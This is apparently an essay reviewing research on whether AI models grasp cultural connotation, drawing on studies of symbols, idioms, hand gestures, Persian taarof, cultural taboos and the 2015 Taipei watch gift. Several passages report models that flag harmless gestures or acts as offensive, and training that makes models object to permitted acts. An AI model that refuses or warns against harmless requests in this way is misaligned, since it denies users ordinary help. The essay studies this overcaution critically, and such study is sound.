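Nearly every object in Dürer's engraving of Melancholy is a symbol, but the models described the picture as cluttered and chaotic. One identified the winged figure as an angel and described a halo that isn't there. The models did better with familiar religious subjects. A Qwen model identified the *pietà*, the dead Christ in his mother's lap, and connected it with grief and maternal love. Another model didn't identify the subject but correctly interpreted the cross and the crown of thorns as signs of the Passion. So even small models have learned some conventions, and apply them when a picture resembles others of its kind.

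### The usual reading

When a model reads Medea as a tender mother or an uncertain round fruit as a peach, it gives the most common reading of what it sees. Fire is a good test of this because it can mean a festival, a rite or a disaster. In *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2025) collected 77 photographs of fire and asked nine models to name the cultural event or tradition. The table gives the range of scores across the nine models.

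| What the photographs showed | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|
| Burning Man (United States) | 60–100% |
| Las Fallas (Spain) | 0–100% |
| Guy Fawkes Night (Britain) | 0–100% |
| Lewes Bonfire (England) | 0–70% |
| Inti Raymi (Peru) | 0–43% |
| Sadeh (Iran) | 0–14% |
| Samhuinn (Scotland) | 0–10% |
| Huobajie, the Torch Festival of the Yi people (China) | 0% |
| Wildfires and burning buildings | 70–100% |

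Yu and colleagues interpret the results as a bias towards Western festivals, but fame on the internet explains them at least as well as region does. Models did badly on the three non-Western festivals, but also on Samhuinn, which takes place in Scotland. The sample is also very small for some festivals. The scores for Guy Fawkes Night are all multiples of a third, which suggests the test used only three photographs of it. The Lewes Bonfire is that town's celebration of Guy Fawkes Night, so a model that gave the more general name wasn't far wrong.

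Yu and colleagues print an example in which GPT-4o correctly identifies Huobajie from the large bonfires and clothing that resembles Yi dress, yet their table lists GPT-4o's score for Huobajie as 0%. The example may be only an illustration, but it is hard to reconcile with that score.

The more worrying mistakes concern emergencies. Qwen2.5-VL-72B misread three of the ten emergencies, and several models labelled one as Guy Fawkes Night, Las Fallas or Burning Man. The prompt asked for a cultural event even though there wasn't one. The researchers did this deliberately, reasoning that users ask leading questions too. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus never made this mistake. The test shows that a leading question can cause a weaker model to mistake a disaster for a celebration, but not how often a model would do so if simply asked what was happening.

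Naming a festival again tests whether a model can identify what a picture shows. None of the scores measures whether the model represents what the fire means to the people around it. For example, a model could recognise every photograph of Sadeh without associating the festival with happiness.

Wei He (2026), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, calls the distance between depicting a thing and signifying something by it a "semiotic gap", and measures it with English idioms. For 100 phrases such as "night owl", there is a picture of the literal meaning (a bird) and one of the idiomatic meaning (somebody who stays up late). A model scores how well each picture fits the phrase, and the literal bias is

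b(t) = S(literal picture, t) − S(idiomatic picture, t)

where t is the phrase and S is the model's score. For "night owl", the open model InternVL3 gave the realistic picture of the bird 0.92 and the picture of the person 0.55, a bias of 0.37. When both pictures were flat, simple drawings, the scores were 0.68 and 0.61, and the bias fell to 0.07. All eight models in the study preferred the literal picture on average, and the bias shrank for all of them with simple drawings. For GPT-5 it was small to start with, and fell from 0.058 to 0.014.

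Preferring the bird isn't clearly a mistake when the phrase appears without context, since owls are awake at night. Wei He therefore ran a second test, in which each model got an explanation of the intended meaning and chose from five pictures. Simple drawings again raised accuracy, from 78.5% to 91.3% for the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and from 42.3% to 58.7% for the CLIP-style models.

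The proposed explanation is that realistic detail draws a model towards the literal meaning. A simpler explanation is that the drawings may just be clearer, since an image generator had redrawn the pictures to bring out the intended meaning and three people had rejected any drawings that failed to do so. Wei He accepts that style and composition could have played a part. The results also have limited bearing on connotation, because a figurative phrase such as "window of opportunity" refers to something different from its literal meaning. All the phrases were English, so the test doesn't compare societies.

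A description can also be typical of a culture but wrong about the object. For *Polytropos* (2026), Jiang, Wang and colleagues had five models describe 374 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty, using photographs and catalogue data. They gave each description to an image generator and asked another model which culture the resulting picture came from. That model identified the recorded culture slightly more often from the generated pictures (54.6 to 59.1%, depending on which model wrote the description) than from the original photographs (52.1%).

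For three of the five models, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, but individual cases show how it could arise. One model described the lion in a Japanese votive painting from 1649 as a protective creature in East Asian tradition, which would fit many images of lions. The description had less about how the lion relates to the inscriptions beside it. Another description reported gold where the image shows yellow. A third identified stone panels as ink paintings in the literati tradition, although according to the museum, someone chose the stones for their natural patterns and mounted them. Calling them ink paintings makes them more conventionally Chinese but misses that their patterns are natural, which is the point of the objects.

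Jiang and colleagues also report that the second model claimed to recognise the specific object in only 0.49% of the redrawn pictures, compared with 2.67% of the originals. The comparison with curators is more useful, because any short description loses most of an object's detail. On the 230 objects that had museum descriptions, redrawing from a curator's text made 10.9% of objects newly recognisable as belonging to their culture, compared with 10.9 to 15.2% for the models' texts. The models therefore added about as much culturally typical detail as curators did, or somewhat more.

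The regional differences were much larger. The second model identified the culture of 80% of the East Asian photographs but only 25% of those from the Americas, and redrawing raised these to 86% and 33%. Nearly all the objects from the Americas were labelled "American", and the model often classified them as European. In one case the description identified the object as American, but the model classified the redrawn version as European Rococo. The model may have been right about the style, since American makers often worked in European styles, but the score can't record style and origin separately.

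### Recognition, convention or setting

The remedy for a mistake depends on its cause. If naming the objects would have led the model to the right answer, the model failed to recognize them. If it needed an explanation of the custom, it didn't know the convention. If it needed to be told where the picture came from, what it was for or who was looking at it, it lacked information about the setting.

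The model knew both Jerome and Catherine but confused them in a second copy of the same painting, which is a failure of recognition. GPT-4o and Gemini made the same kind of error when they mistook a persimmon for a peach in a Chinese rebus. In a related test, Li and colleagues showed models handwritten Chinese characters with deliberate errors. The models silently corrected malformed characters to the nearest real ones, which suggests that some symbols are lost before the models interpret them. Better image processing should help with all of these problems, and recognition is where progress is easiest to expect.

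In the clearest example of a model missing a convention, Claude 3 Opus correctly identified bok choy in a Chinese work but didn't connect it with moral integrity, which it signifies because its name sounds like a word for "incorruptible". Better visual recognition wouldn't have supplied that meaning, but an explanation might have. When Zhang and colleagues uploaded a document with 68 annotated works to a custom version of GPT-4V, it chose the right wish for 66% of 120 other works, compared with 27% for the ordinary version on the full collection. The test was small, and popular puns recur, so the document may have contained some of the answers. Still, the result suggests that the model partly lacked information that a reference book could provide. The second Medea example is similar, because the model recognized the blade but needed the myth to interpret it.

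The wildfire error is mainly a failure to account for setting. The model recognised flames and associated bonfires with Guy Fawkes Night, but it didn't account for the lack of a celebration in the image, and the question was misleading. The missing "astronomy scene" label is probably the same kind of failure, if the reason for the label is in the book and not in the picture.

Failures of setting look rare in these tests partly because the models had few chances to make them. When a prompt gives a painting's title, artist and culture, the model can skip much of what Gombrich asked interpreters to do first. People who send a model a photograph of a doorstep or a table seldom include such information. Apart from the fires, the tests also hardly ever showed the same motif in two settings, so a model could do well by always giving a symbol its most common meaning. None of the studies varied the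 viewer, either. A stricter test would show a swastika on a doorstep at Diwali and the same shape on a banner at a rally, and require the model to say what each would convey to a particular viewer.

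## From knowing a connotation to acting on it

Americans cross their fingers to wish somebody luck, but in parts of Vietnam the gesture can be deeply offensive, particularly to women. A traveller could know this and still cross her fingers out of habit when a Vietnamese friend leaves for an exam. Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues built MC-SIGNS for *Mind the Gesture* (2025) to test whether AI models make this kind of mistake. The dataset contains 288 gesture-country pairs, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries. About five people rated each pair as hateful, offensive, rude or not offensive, and explained what the gesture means there. The raters came from the right region but not always the right country, so an Indonesian could have rated a gesture for Vietnam. The researchers treated a gesture as offensive if at least three raters objected to it or at least one called it hateful.

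### Judging a gesture and choosing one

A direct question, such as "How offensive are crossed fingers in Vietnam?", supplies the gesture and the audience in μ_con(I, a, s), and the model has to give the meaning. An indirect question, such as "Which hand gesture do people use to wish someone luck in Vietnam?", supplies the audience and the meaning, and the model has to find a gesture that fits. The indirect question also gives no hint that a gesture could offend.

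The indirect questions cover ten gestures that are harmless or friendly in the United States. A model makes an error if it recommends the American gesture in a country where people find it offensive. GPT-4, working from text alone, made this error 36.2% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B made it 69% of the time. The language models' error rates are all multiples of 1/58, so the test probably had only 58 gesture–country pairs. The image generator DALL-E 3 did worse, drawing the offensive gesture in 84.1% of cases when the prompt asked for a person with a purpose such as wishing someone luck.

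GPT-4o took a different version of the test, which showed a picture of the gesture and asked a yes-or-no question such as "Can I use this gesture to wish someone luck in Vietnam?" It answered wrongly in 82.8% of cases. Yet when shown pictures of gestures and asked directly how offensive each one was, it identified 87% of the offensive ones. If both figures applied to the same pairs of gesture and country, then for at least about 70% of them (87 + 82.8 − 100) GPT-4o would have called the gesture offensive in one answer and approved its use in the other. The direct questions covered all 25 gestures, so the actual overlap is unknown.

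Much of what looks like unused knowledge of Vietnam may be a general tendency to call hand gestures offensive, which appears when the question asks about offence but not when it begins "Can I". GPT-4o called 58% of the harmless gestures offensive. In a smaller comparison, of gestures that are harmless in the United States but offensive elsewhere, it called 86.7% offensive when the question named the other country and 70% when it named the United States, a difference of only 16.7 percentage points.

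The gap between GPT-4o's warnings and its recommendations has three possible explanations. The model may never have learned what crossed fingers mean in Vietnam. It may have learned the meaning but fail to recall it when a question is about luck. Or it may flag everything as risky when a question mentions offence, in which case its correct warnings would not be evidence of knowledge. Further tests can partly distinguish these explanations. A hint that contains no cultural facts should help only a model that has already learned them, and a model that flags everything should object to harmless things nearly as often as to offensive ones.

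Choosing which idiom to use is harder for models than judging what an idiom means, even when a wrong choice wouldn't offend anyone. In *Beyond Understanding*, Attia, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on 150 Egyptian Arabic idioms from a book published in 1949. In one task, the models chose between two explanations of an idiom. In another, they chose which of two idioms belonged in a sentence. GPT-4.1 drafted the sentences. A native speaker revised or replaced 77 of them and picked a plausible wrong idiom for each sentence.

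With two options, a model that knows nothing scores 50%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score p is

p = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2p − 1

The table gives the scores and the value of k that each implies, for the average model and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best at choosing idioms.

| Task | Average score | Implied share known | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Implied share known |
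|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the idiom's meaning | 78.5% | 57% | 95.3% | 91% |
| Choose the meaning, with a sentence that uses the idiom | 89.2% | 78% | 96.7% | 93% |
| Choose the idiom for a sentence | 64.5% | 29% | 85.3% | 71% |

Correcting for guesses doubles the average gap, from 14 percentage points to 28. The correction is rough, because a model can also choose based on partial understanding. Having two idioms to deal with is unlikely to explain the gap, since knowing either one would often be enough to choose correctly. A more likely reason is that a model can recognise a meaning it couldn't have recalled, as people do in a foreign language. Attia and colleagues also found that most of the idioms that most models misunderstood were not among those that most models misused.

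The same correction for guessing has the opposite effect on a newer study of social norms. For *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,261 everyday situations set in 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present, which the host should put aside and open later. When choosing between two actions, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B picked the one that fit the documented norm 76%, 84% and 87% of the time, respectively. When they gave advice in their own words, it followed the norm only 58%, 63% and 75% of the time. Arif and colleagues conclude that models choose the right behaviour far more often than they produce it. But after correcting for guesses, the scores for choosing imply that the models knew the norm in 51%, 67% and 75% of cases, close to their scores for free advice. Free advice can also be right by luck, so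 the correction may go too far. Even so, a higher score on multiple choice than on free answers is weak evidence that a model has knowledge it fails to use.

### Hints that contain no cultural facts

Units of measurement provide a cleaner test. For *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) used an AI model to write nearly 5,000 conversations, most with hints about which of ten countries the user comes from. A French user might mention buying a thermometer from Fnac.com, or give a phone number in the French format. In most conversations, the user then shows a photograph to the model being tested and asks for a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price. The model should answer in the user's own units, giving the same thermometer reading as 40 °C to a French user and 104 °F to an American.

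When asked directly, the models identified the user's country about 80% of the time after one cue and almost always after two. Their choice of units improved much more slowly and still lagged after two cues. When the researchers told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the best models chose the right units at least as often as they had identified the right country. The instruction names no country or unit, so these models must already have known that the user was French and that the French use Celsius, but failed to connect the two. Even with the instruction, smaller models still identified the country noticeably more often than they chose the right units.

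Units of measurement are conventions, but they don't carry connotations. Because 40 °C and 104 °F are the same temperature, a French user who gets Fahrenheit is inconvenienced but not insulted. The experiment is therefore evidence only about the mechanism, and doesn't settle whether a model should adapt to a nationality it has guessed. But avoiding crossed fingers in Vietnam takes the same two steps, so a model could fail there in the same way. Similarly, amplifying a few internal units in image generators made them draw regional detail that a plain caption had not brought out.

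Persian courtesy is closer to connotation. When an Iranian taxi driver says "Be my guest this time", he is literally offering a free ride, but by convention the offer is a courtesy and the passenger should insist on paying. Iranians call this ritual politeness *taarof*. It includes refusing food before accepting it, playing down compliments and repeating an invitation that a guest has declined. An outsider who takes the words literally can misread the feeling behind them. When one non-Iranian in the study described below was told to imagine a host who offers chocolate and says "I won't take no for an answer", the participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

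*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, on 450 short role-plays. About 70% call for taarof. In the rest it would be out of place, as when an employee brings a traditional tea for everyone and a refusal could seem disrespectful. GPT-4 judged each reply against the behaviour Iranians would expect, and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 50. For comparison, 33 people each answered 30 of the role-plays.

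| Who answered | Right when taarof was expected | Right when taarof was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| 11 heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| 11 non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

In English, the models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. Translating the scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score on the taarof scenarios from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's by 33 points. Translation adds no information about who should pay for a taxi, so these models must already have had much of the relevant knowledge but not used it in English. The two smallest models gained only 11 to 13 points. However, a model could also score higher just by becoming more deferential in Persian, which would also make it refuse the tea.

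The English prompts said that the scene took place in Iran, but deleting those words hardly changed the larger models' scores. Veselovsky and colleagues found the reverse with pumpkins, where GPT-4o gave the local answer when the question named Japan but not when it was merely in Japanese. Models may learn these two kinds of knowledge differently. A text in any language can state the colour of Japanese pumpkins, whereas taarof is a way of talking that a model can pick up from Persian conversations in which nobody explains it. Such a model could practise taarof in Persian without connecting it to the word "Iran" in an English prompt. If that is right, the people who most need advice, such as an English speaker about to meet her Iranian in-laws, are also the most likely to get bad advice.

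A model can also give a correct reply while misunderstanding what an act means. In one scenario, a female colleague offers to share her lunch. GPT-4o declined, as taarof requires, but explained that sharing food would not be appropriate "especially given our genders". An Iranian woman might well find that reply more offensive than a plain yes. GPT-4o was right 43.6% of the time when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when the other person was a man, although the expected behaviour was the same. Gender stereotypes may therefore account for some of its correct answers.

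Arif and colleagues looked for knowledge that the models had but didn't use. They added a false statement to each prompt, such as that Indonesians open presents immediately. The share of good advice fell to 18% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 43% for Qwen. On a smaller set of scenarios, they then stopped everything after the user's message, including the answer, from drawing directly on the false statement. Gemma's share of good advice rose from 14.2% to 66.5%, close to the 68.0% it reached without the false statement. They conclude that the model still had the knowledge but the false statement had overridden it.

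The recovery is unsurprising, because an answer that can't draw directly on a statement is likely to resemble one given without it. Blocking the statement in just six of Gemma's 48 layers had 86% of the full effect, which is more informative. There was also some sign that the models represented the conflict. The researchers found a direction in the hidden states that separated false statements from true ones only when the prompt named the country. In Qwen, it predicted fairly well whether the model would resist the false statement, but in Llama and Gemma it did little better than chance. So a model can act against what it has learned about a country, at least when a user has misinformed it, which was not the case for GPT-4o and crossed fingers.

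### Help that contains the answer

Other studies improved models' answers by giving them information, which makes it harder to tell what the models already knew. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced SAGE, a benchmark of 4,530 questions in Chinese and Spanish about 210 concepts, set in situations such as weddings, film discussions and mourning rituals. The questions don't name the concept they test, and many of the wrong options are typical misunderstandings, such as assuming that a symbol means the same thing everywhere.

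GPT-4o, the best model, scored 41% in Chinese and 40% in Spanish. Its scores rose to 85% and 75% when the prompt included a one-sentence definition of the concept, and to 91% and 81% (86% in the paper's text) when it included a detailed explanation of how the cultures differ. Guo and colleagues conclude that models often have the relevant cultural knowledge but fail to retrieve and apply it.

Improvement after reading an explanation doesn't show that a model already had the knowledge, because the explanation supplies it. The one-sentence definition is better evidence, since it produced most of the gain with much less information. It may have prompted GPT-4o to use what it already knew. But it also identified the concept the question was about, and working that out was part of the test. In the one case that the researchers print in full, every model still failed after reading the definition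 and succeeded only with the detailed explanation, which fits missing knowledge better than unused knowledge.

The lowest scores are hard to interpret. The smallest Llama model got 4% in Chinese, although a fifth of the questions are true-or-false and guessing on those alone would earn about 10%. The model may often have failed to give a usable answer, which counts as a mistake.

Three native speakers labelled each of 150 Egyptian idioms and 198 Arabic proverbs as positive, negative or neutral. All three agreed on 104 of the idioms but only 105 of the proverbs, and Attia and colleagues tested the models only on these. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the speakers' label for 89 of the 104 idioms (85.58%). When the models labelled an idiom's explanation instead of the idiom itself, their accuracy rose by an average of 22 points.

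An average model can therefore usually tell that a plainly stated meaning is unflattering. Its main difficulty is working out what the idiom means. The researchers illustrate this with an Egyptian proverb about not selling water in the water-sellers' quarter, which warns people against trying to outsmart experts. A model that doesn't know the proverb's meaning has little basis for judging its connotation. Explanations made less difference for the strongest models. The highest score for explanations was 89.42%, so roughly one label in ten was still wrong, and those errors can't be due to ignorance of the idiom.

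These labels measure connotation only loosely. An idiom that means "to go bankrupt" would be negative in any wording because bankruptcy is bad, so the label partly reflects what the idiom refers to. The 46 idioms that the test leaves out may also be the ones that matter most for acting well. If three Egyptians can't agree whether an expression is an insult, its tone probably depends on who says it and where, and a model that uses it has to judge both.

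Worked examples can both teach a model something new and prompt it to use what it already knows. Twelve examples of taarof raised Llama 3's score on such scenarios from 37.2% to 57.6%. Gohari Sadr and colleagues take this as a sign of latent knowledge, but someone who had never heard of Iran could also infer from twelve examples that one should refuse at first. Further training on pairs of better and worse replies raised the model's score to 79.5%, close to that of the native speakers. This shows that a small model can learn the practice, but not how much it knew beforehand.

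Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, and nobody seems to have rerun MC-SIGNS on newer ones. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from some of the same researchers, is the closest substitute. It contains 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries, and the pictures in each pair differ in one key detail. For example, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with either four koi carp or three, and the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". The model has to say whether each picture shows something culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral in the country named, and it must get both pictures right to score. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 25.3% of pairs and GPT-5.2 on 22.7%. Random guessing would succeed on about 11%.

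To test whether vision was the problem, *NormViz* replaced the pictures with written descriptions, and scores rose to 40.8% for Gemini and 45.3% for GPT-5.2. The question already names the country and asks directly about acceptability, so a model should need little further prompting to recall the custom. The paper attributes most of the remaining failures to a lack of cultural knowledge and difficulty reasoning with it.

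The paper's own training experiment suggests that scores also depend on how well a model applies what it knows or uses the three labels. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 64,000 pictures with explanations, after removing the customs that appear in the test. The model's score still rose from 14.9% to 27.7%, above Gemini's. It can't have learned the tested customs from that material, so it must have improved at one or both of these skills. The right label isn't always obvious, since people may differ over whether a red envelope is "meaningful" or merely normal. The researchers kept fewer than four in ten of the candidate pairs, partly because they required most raters to agree.

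### Caution without discrimination

A model can score well on detecting offensive gestures by objecting to every gesture. In MC-SIGNS, the small model Gemma-2B flagged 99% of the offensive gestures but correctly accepted only 1% of the harmless ones. It also had the lowest error rate among the language models on indirect requests, at 19%, but that test only counts an error when a model recommends the offensive gesture. A model can avoid this error by recommending a useless gesture, without knowing anything about the country.

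Vision-language models that already flagged too many gestures as offensive flagged even more when given a description of the setting. Yerukola and colleagues added descriptions that usually placed offensive gestures in scenes where they would offend and harmless gestures in scenes where they would be fine. With these descriptions, the models caught 80–94% of the offensive gestures, up from 70–87%, but cleared only 15–33% of the harmless ones, down from 30–42%. The descriptions seem to have acted as a general warning instead of helping the models tell the two kinds of gesture apart.

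The best evidence on caution comes from *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which measures knowledge, behaviour and false alarms. The researchers collected more than 2,020 taboos from 77 countries and territories. One is giving a Chinese man a green hat, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. Green hats have positive associations in Saudi Arabia. The researchers test knowledge by asking whether one can give a green hat to a Chinese man, and test for false alarms by asking the same about a Saudi. They test behaviour by hiding the taboo in a question that seems harmless, such as a request for help choosing a green hat for a Chinese father-in-law. The table gives the results in English for five of the 12 models.

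| Model | Answered correctly about taboos | Objected to harmless acts | Went along with hidden taboos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.1% | 19.7% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.9% | 10.8% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.3% | 13.2% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.6% | 20.7% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.2% | 29.3% | 82.3% |

GPT-4o-mini answered about 76% of the questions on taboos correctly but objected to only 20% of the harmless acts, so it could usually distinguish the two, as with the Chinese and Saudi hats, and was not just wary of everything. Yet it went along with 71% of the hidden taboos. If the questions were spread evenly over the taboos, it answered correctly about at least 47% of the taboos that it also violated (76.1 + 71.4 − 100), although some of the correct answers would be lucky guesses.

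The hidden questions are demanding because they treat the gift as already decided. When a user asks which hat to buy, a model fails if it just answers without warning that the gift could be a problem. This is still a fair test, because a user who knew enough to ask whether green hats were a problem would hardly need the warning.

Reasoning before answering helped only a little. Qwen3-14B went along with 72.5% of the hidden taboos with reasoning apparently switched off, and with 67.0% when it could reason. The two-step instruction in the study of units helped much more, perhaps because it told the models what to reason about. Nobody has reported trying a comparable instruction on the hidden taboos.

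### Which explanation fits which failure

Caution can make a model's warnings look better informed than they are, but it can't explain the bad recommendations. A model that was always cautious would never have approved crossed fingers for Vietnam. GPT-4o was cautious when judging gestures, which inflated its score on that task, but not when someone wanted to use one. MC-SIGNS is therefore weaker evidence of unused knowledge than its two headline figures suggest, since the model may not have known much about Vietnam in the first place.

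The case that models have cultural knowledge they don't use rests on studies that either helped models without giving them cultural facts or measured knowledge and false alarms separately. In the tests with the two-step instruction, the Persian prompts and the taboo questions, models failed to act on things they demonstrably knew. These things were mostly well documented. Encyclopedias cover units, and models can learn taarof from a large literature in Persian.

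Models are more likely to lack cultural knowledge that is rare in their training data. When Attia and colleagues removed the last word of a proverb, the models restored it for 75% of English proverbs on average but only 11% of Arabic ones. This difference suggests that they had seen far fewer Arabic proverbs. They could still often choose the right explanation of an Arabic proverb, so understanding a saying doesn't require memorising it. In *NormViz*, scores were lowest for sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and South-East Asia, even though every question named the country.

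The remedy depends on whether a model lacks knowledge of a connotation or fails to use it. An instruction to consider the audience is easy to add but can only bring out what the model has already learned. Training can add knowledge, but it can also make a model overcautious. When He and colleagues trained models on answers that explained cultural taboos, the models recognised and respected more of them but also began to object to harmless acts. Adding questions and answers based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and values, reduced these mistaken objections.

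## Does aligning AI across cultures require knowledge of connotation

Aligning an AI system usually means getting it to act on human values such as respect, honesty and care. A system could hold all of these values and still recommend crossed fingers to a visitor in Vietnam. That possibility suggests an argument that good values aren't enough:

1. Whether an act is appropriate depends partly on what it means to the people it affects.
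2. Part of that meaning is connotation, which can differ between societies while reference stays the same.
3. A system that tracks only reference will therefore sometimes insult or mislead people while following the values its developers gave it.
4. A system aligned across cultures has to be able to avoid this.
5. So it needs to represent connotation.

### A watch for the mayor of Taipei

In January 2015 Susan Kramer, a British transport minister, visited Taipei and gave the mayor, Ko Wen-je, a pocket watch. According to Gulf Times' *UK minister Taipei mayor in double gaffe*, "giving a clock" sounds like "attending an old person's funeral" in Chinese, and clocks and watches are traditionally taboo as presents. Kramer apologised and explained that she had thought the gift could only be positive, because in Britain a watch is precious and "nothing is more important than time".

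The case fits each step of the argument. Whether the gift was suitable depended on what it would convey to Ko and to the people watching. The watch suggested the value of time in London but a funeral in Taipei. Kramer wanted to honour her host, and a unique item from the House of Lords was a good choice by that standard. An assistant with her values and knowledge would have chosen it too. To serve a minister well abroad, the assistant would also have needed to know what the watch connoted in Taipei.

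The case is less dramatic than the headlines suggest, though. When a reporter asked Ko about the gift, he joked that he might sell it to a scrap dealer because it was useless to him. He didn't mention funerals. Politicians and newspapers in Taiwan then attacked his rudeness, not Kramer's gift. He apologised the next day, according to Gulf News' *Taipei mayor apologises to British minister over watch gaffe*, and Kramer said she wasn't offended. The watch caused embarrassment, but it isn't clear that it insulted anyone.

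### Good intentions and local disapproval

One objection to the first premise is that intentions matter more than connotations, and that outcome gives it some support. The Irish Times' *Taipei mayor ticked off over remarks about gift of pocket watch* says the usual rule for doing business in Asia is to behave genuinely and try to show respect. Kramer did both, and her hosts' press largely spared her criticism.

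But good intentions affect how much we blame someone, not whether the act was appropriate. Kramer apologised, so she evidently thought there was something to excuse. A visitor can plead ignorance once, but that excuse is weaker for an AI system that repeats the same mistake with thousands of users. The user also has to hand over the clock, to a host who doesn't know that the system's advice was well meant.

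A different objection is that appropriateness depends on what people approve of, regardless of what the act means to them. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), by a group based mainly at Google DeepMind, argues that a norm exists where a widely shared pattern of approval or disapproval encourages a behaviour. On this account, the content of norms is largely arbitrary. A word can be a slur even if its literal meaning is innocent. Societies differ over what colour to wear to a funeral, and one group of religious dissenters accepted persecution rather than change the number of fingers they used to make the sign of the cross.

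These examples support the second premise, but the theory behind them gives some reason to doubt the first. Leibo and colleagues think people mostly act by completing a pattern, as if asking what a person like them does in a situation like this. A system could likewise learn that people in Taiwan don't give clocks as gifts without learning that the gift is associated with funerals.

An AI system that knows only the rule against giving clocks to Chinese people would cope with clocks but might struggle to tell whether the rule covers watches. The taboo comes from a pun. BuzzFeed News' *Here's A List Of Things You Should Never Give A Chinese Guest* explains that Mandarin speakers pronounce both "clock" and "end" as *zhōng*. The word for a watch is *biǎo*. In South China Morning Post's *Taipei mayor gets a ticking off*, Stephen Chen, a former Taiwanese representative to the United States, insisted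 that a pocket watch isn't a clock and that people shouldn't treat it as one. Someone who knows about the pun can see that he has a point, and can also guess that a clock would be a worse gift for a hospital patient than for a student.

Knowing what an act means therefore matters most where there is no settled pattern of approval. This role is smaller than the first premise implies, but it is still important because people from different societies often meet in situations for which neither side has a rule.

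### Whose connotation?

Chen and the reporters disagreed about what a watch means in Taiwan. Such disagreement is a problem for the second premise because it makes it hard to say what a society's connotation is. Countries are also a crude unit for describing connotations. When Texan politicians gave Taiwan's president a clock in 2017, BuzzFeed News reported confusion over how Taiwan's taboos differ from mainland China's.

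*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports similar disagreements from workshops with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. The participants wrote prompts about their own cultures and judged the pictures an AI model produced. Some complaints were about accuracy, such as a misshapen Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest building. Participants also noticed missing beaches, saris from the wrong region, and Chinese-looking lanterns at a Sinhalese new year.

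Other complaints were about connotation. One Pakistani man objected that everybody in the pictures had a beard. Many Pakistani men do have beards, so no single picture was wrong, but to the group, the set as a whole seemed to repeat a Western stereotype. A test that scores pictures one at a time would not detect this pattern.

The participants also disagreed with each other. Some thought pictures of Pakistani women in traditional clothes made the country look backward. Another replied that such clothes represented the culture better than the clothes of a small minority would. The same participant described crop tops as "very me" but didn't expect to see them in a picture of a bazaar.

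Qadri and colleagues call tests that check only observable details "thin". They argue for adding "thick" evaluations, in which members of the communities depicted help decide what to measure. The terms come from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink includes only the closing of an eye, while a thick one also includes what the wink signalled.

This disagreement doesn't refute the second premise, because if connotations vary within Pakistan as well as between Pakistan and Britain, a system has more to learn. But it does count against storing one connotation per country. The audience in μ_con(I, a, s) has to be narrower than a nation, and the answer has to allow for a range of opinions. If a system represents that most people in Taipei would avoid giving a clock and some would avoid giving a watch, it can advise against both without implying that everyone agrees.

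Current tests and models both fall short of this. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark for AI agents that excludes norms people within a country disagree about. That is sensible for a test that needs right answers, but it leaves out cases like the watch. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, describes a study in which eight models answered questions about 170 countries. All eight treated food like currency, as if each country had its own and shared nothing with its neighbours. Although this finding concerns food rather than connotation, a model that learns cuisines as separate national labels may well learn customs the same way.

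### Judging an interpretation when people disagree

*From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) distinguishes agreeing with an interpretation from finding it well supported, so that scholars can evaluate a model's interpretation without first settling which one is right. The paper's example is a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen, in which an old woman reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem". One reader may see a hint of her approaching death, and another a gentle joke about a practical woman inspecting heaven. Scholars could check a model's answer for invented evidence and judge how well the evidence supports it, while still disagreeing about which reading is more plausible.

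By that standard, a good answer about the watch would mention the pun, explain that Mandarin has another word for a watch, and say that people differ. It would not have to declare Chen right or wrong.

This approach and thick evaluation can conflict. Participants in the South Asian workshops often couldn't explain what was wrong with a picture beyond saying "there's a vibe". An examiner who wants evidence would mark that answer down, although somebody who grew up in Lahore may well be right about how a picture of Lahore feels. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason by distinguishing explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand in conversation. People enforce implicit norms consistently without being able to state them. Requiring documentary evidence therefore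 suits allusions and symbols with a recorded history, while community members' reactions are a better guide to how a picture strikes people now.

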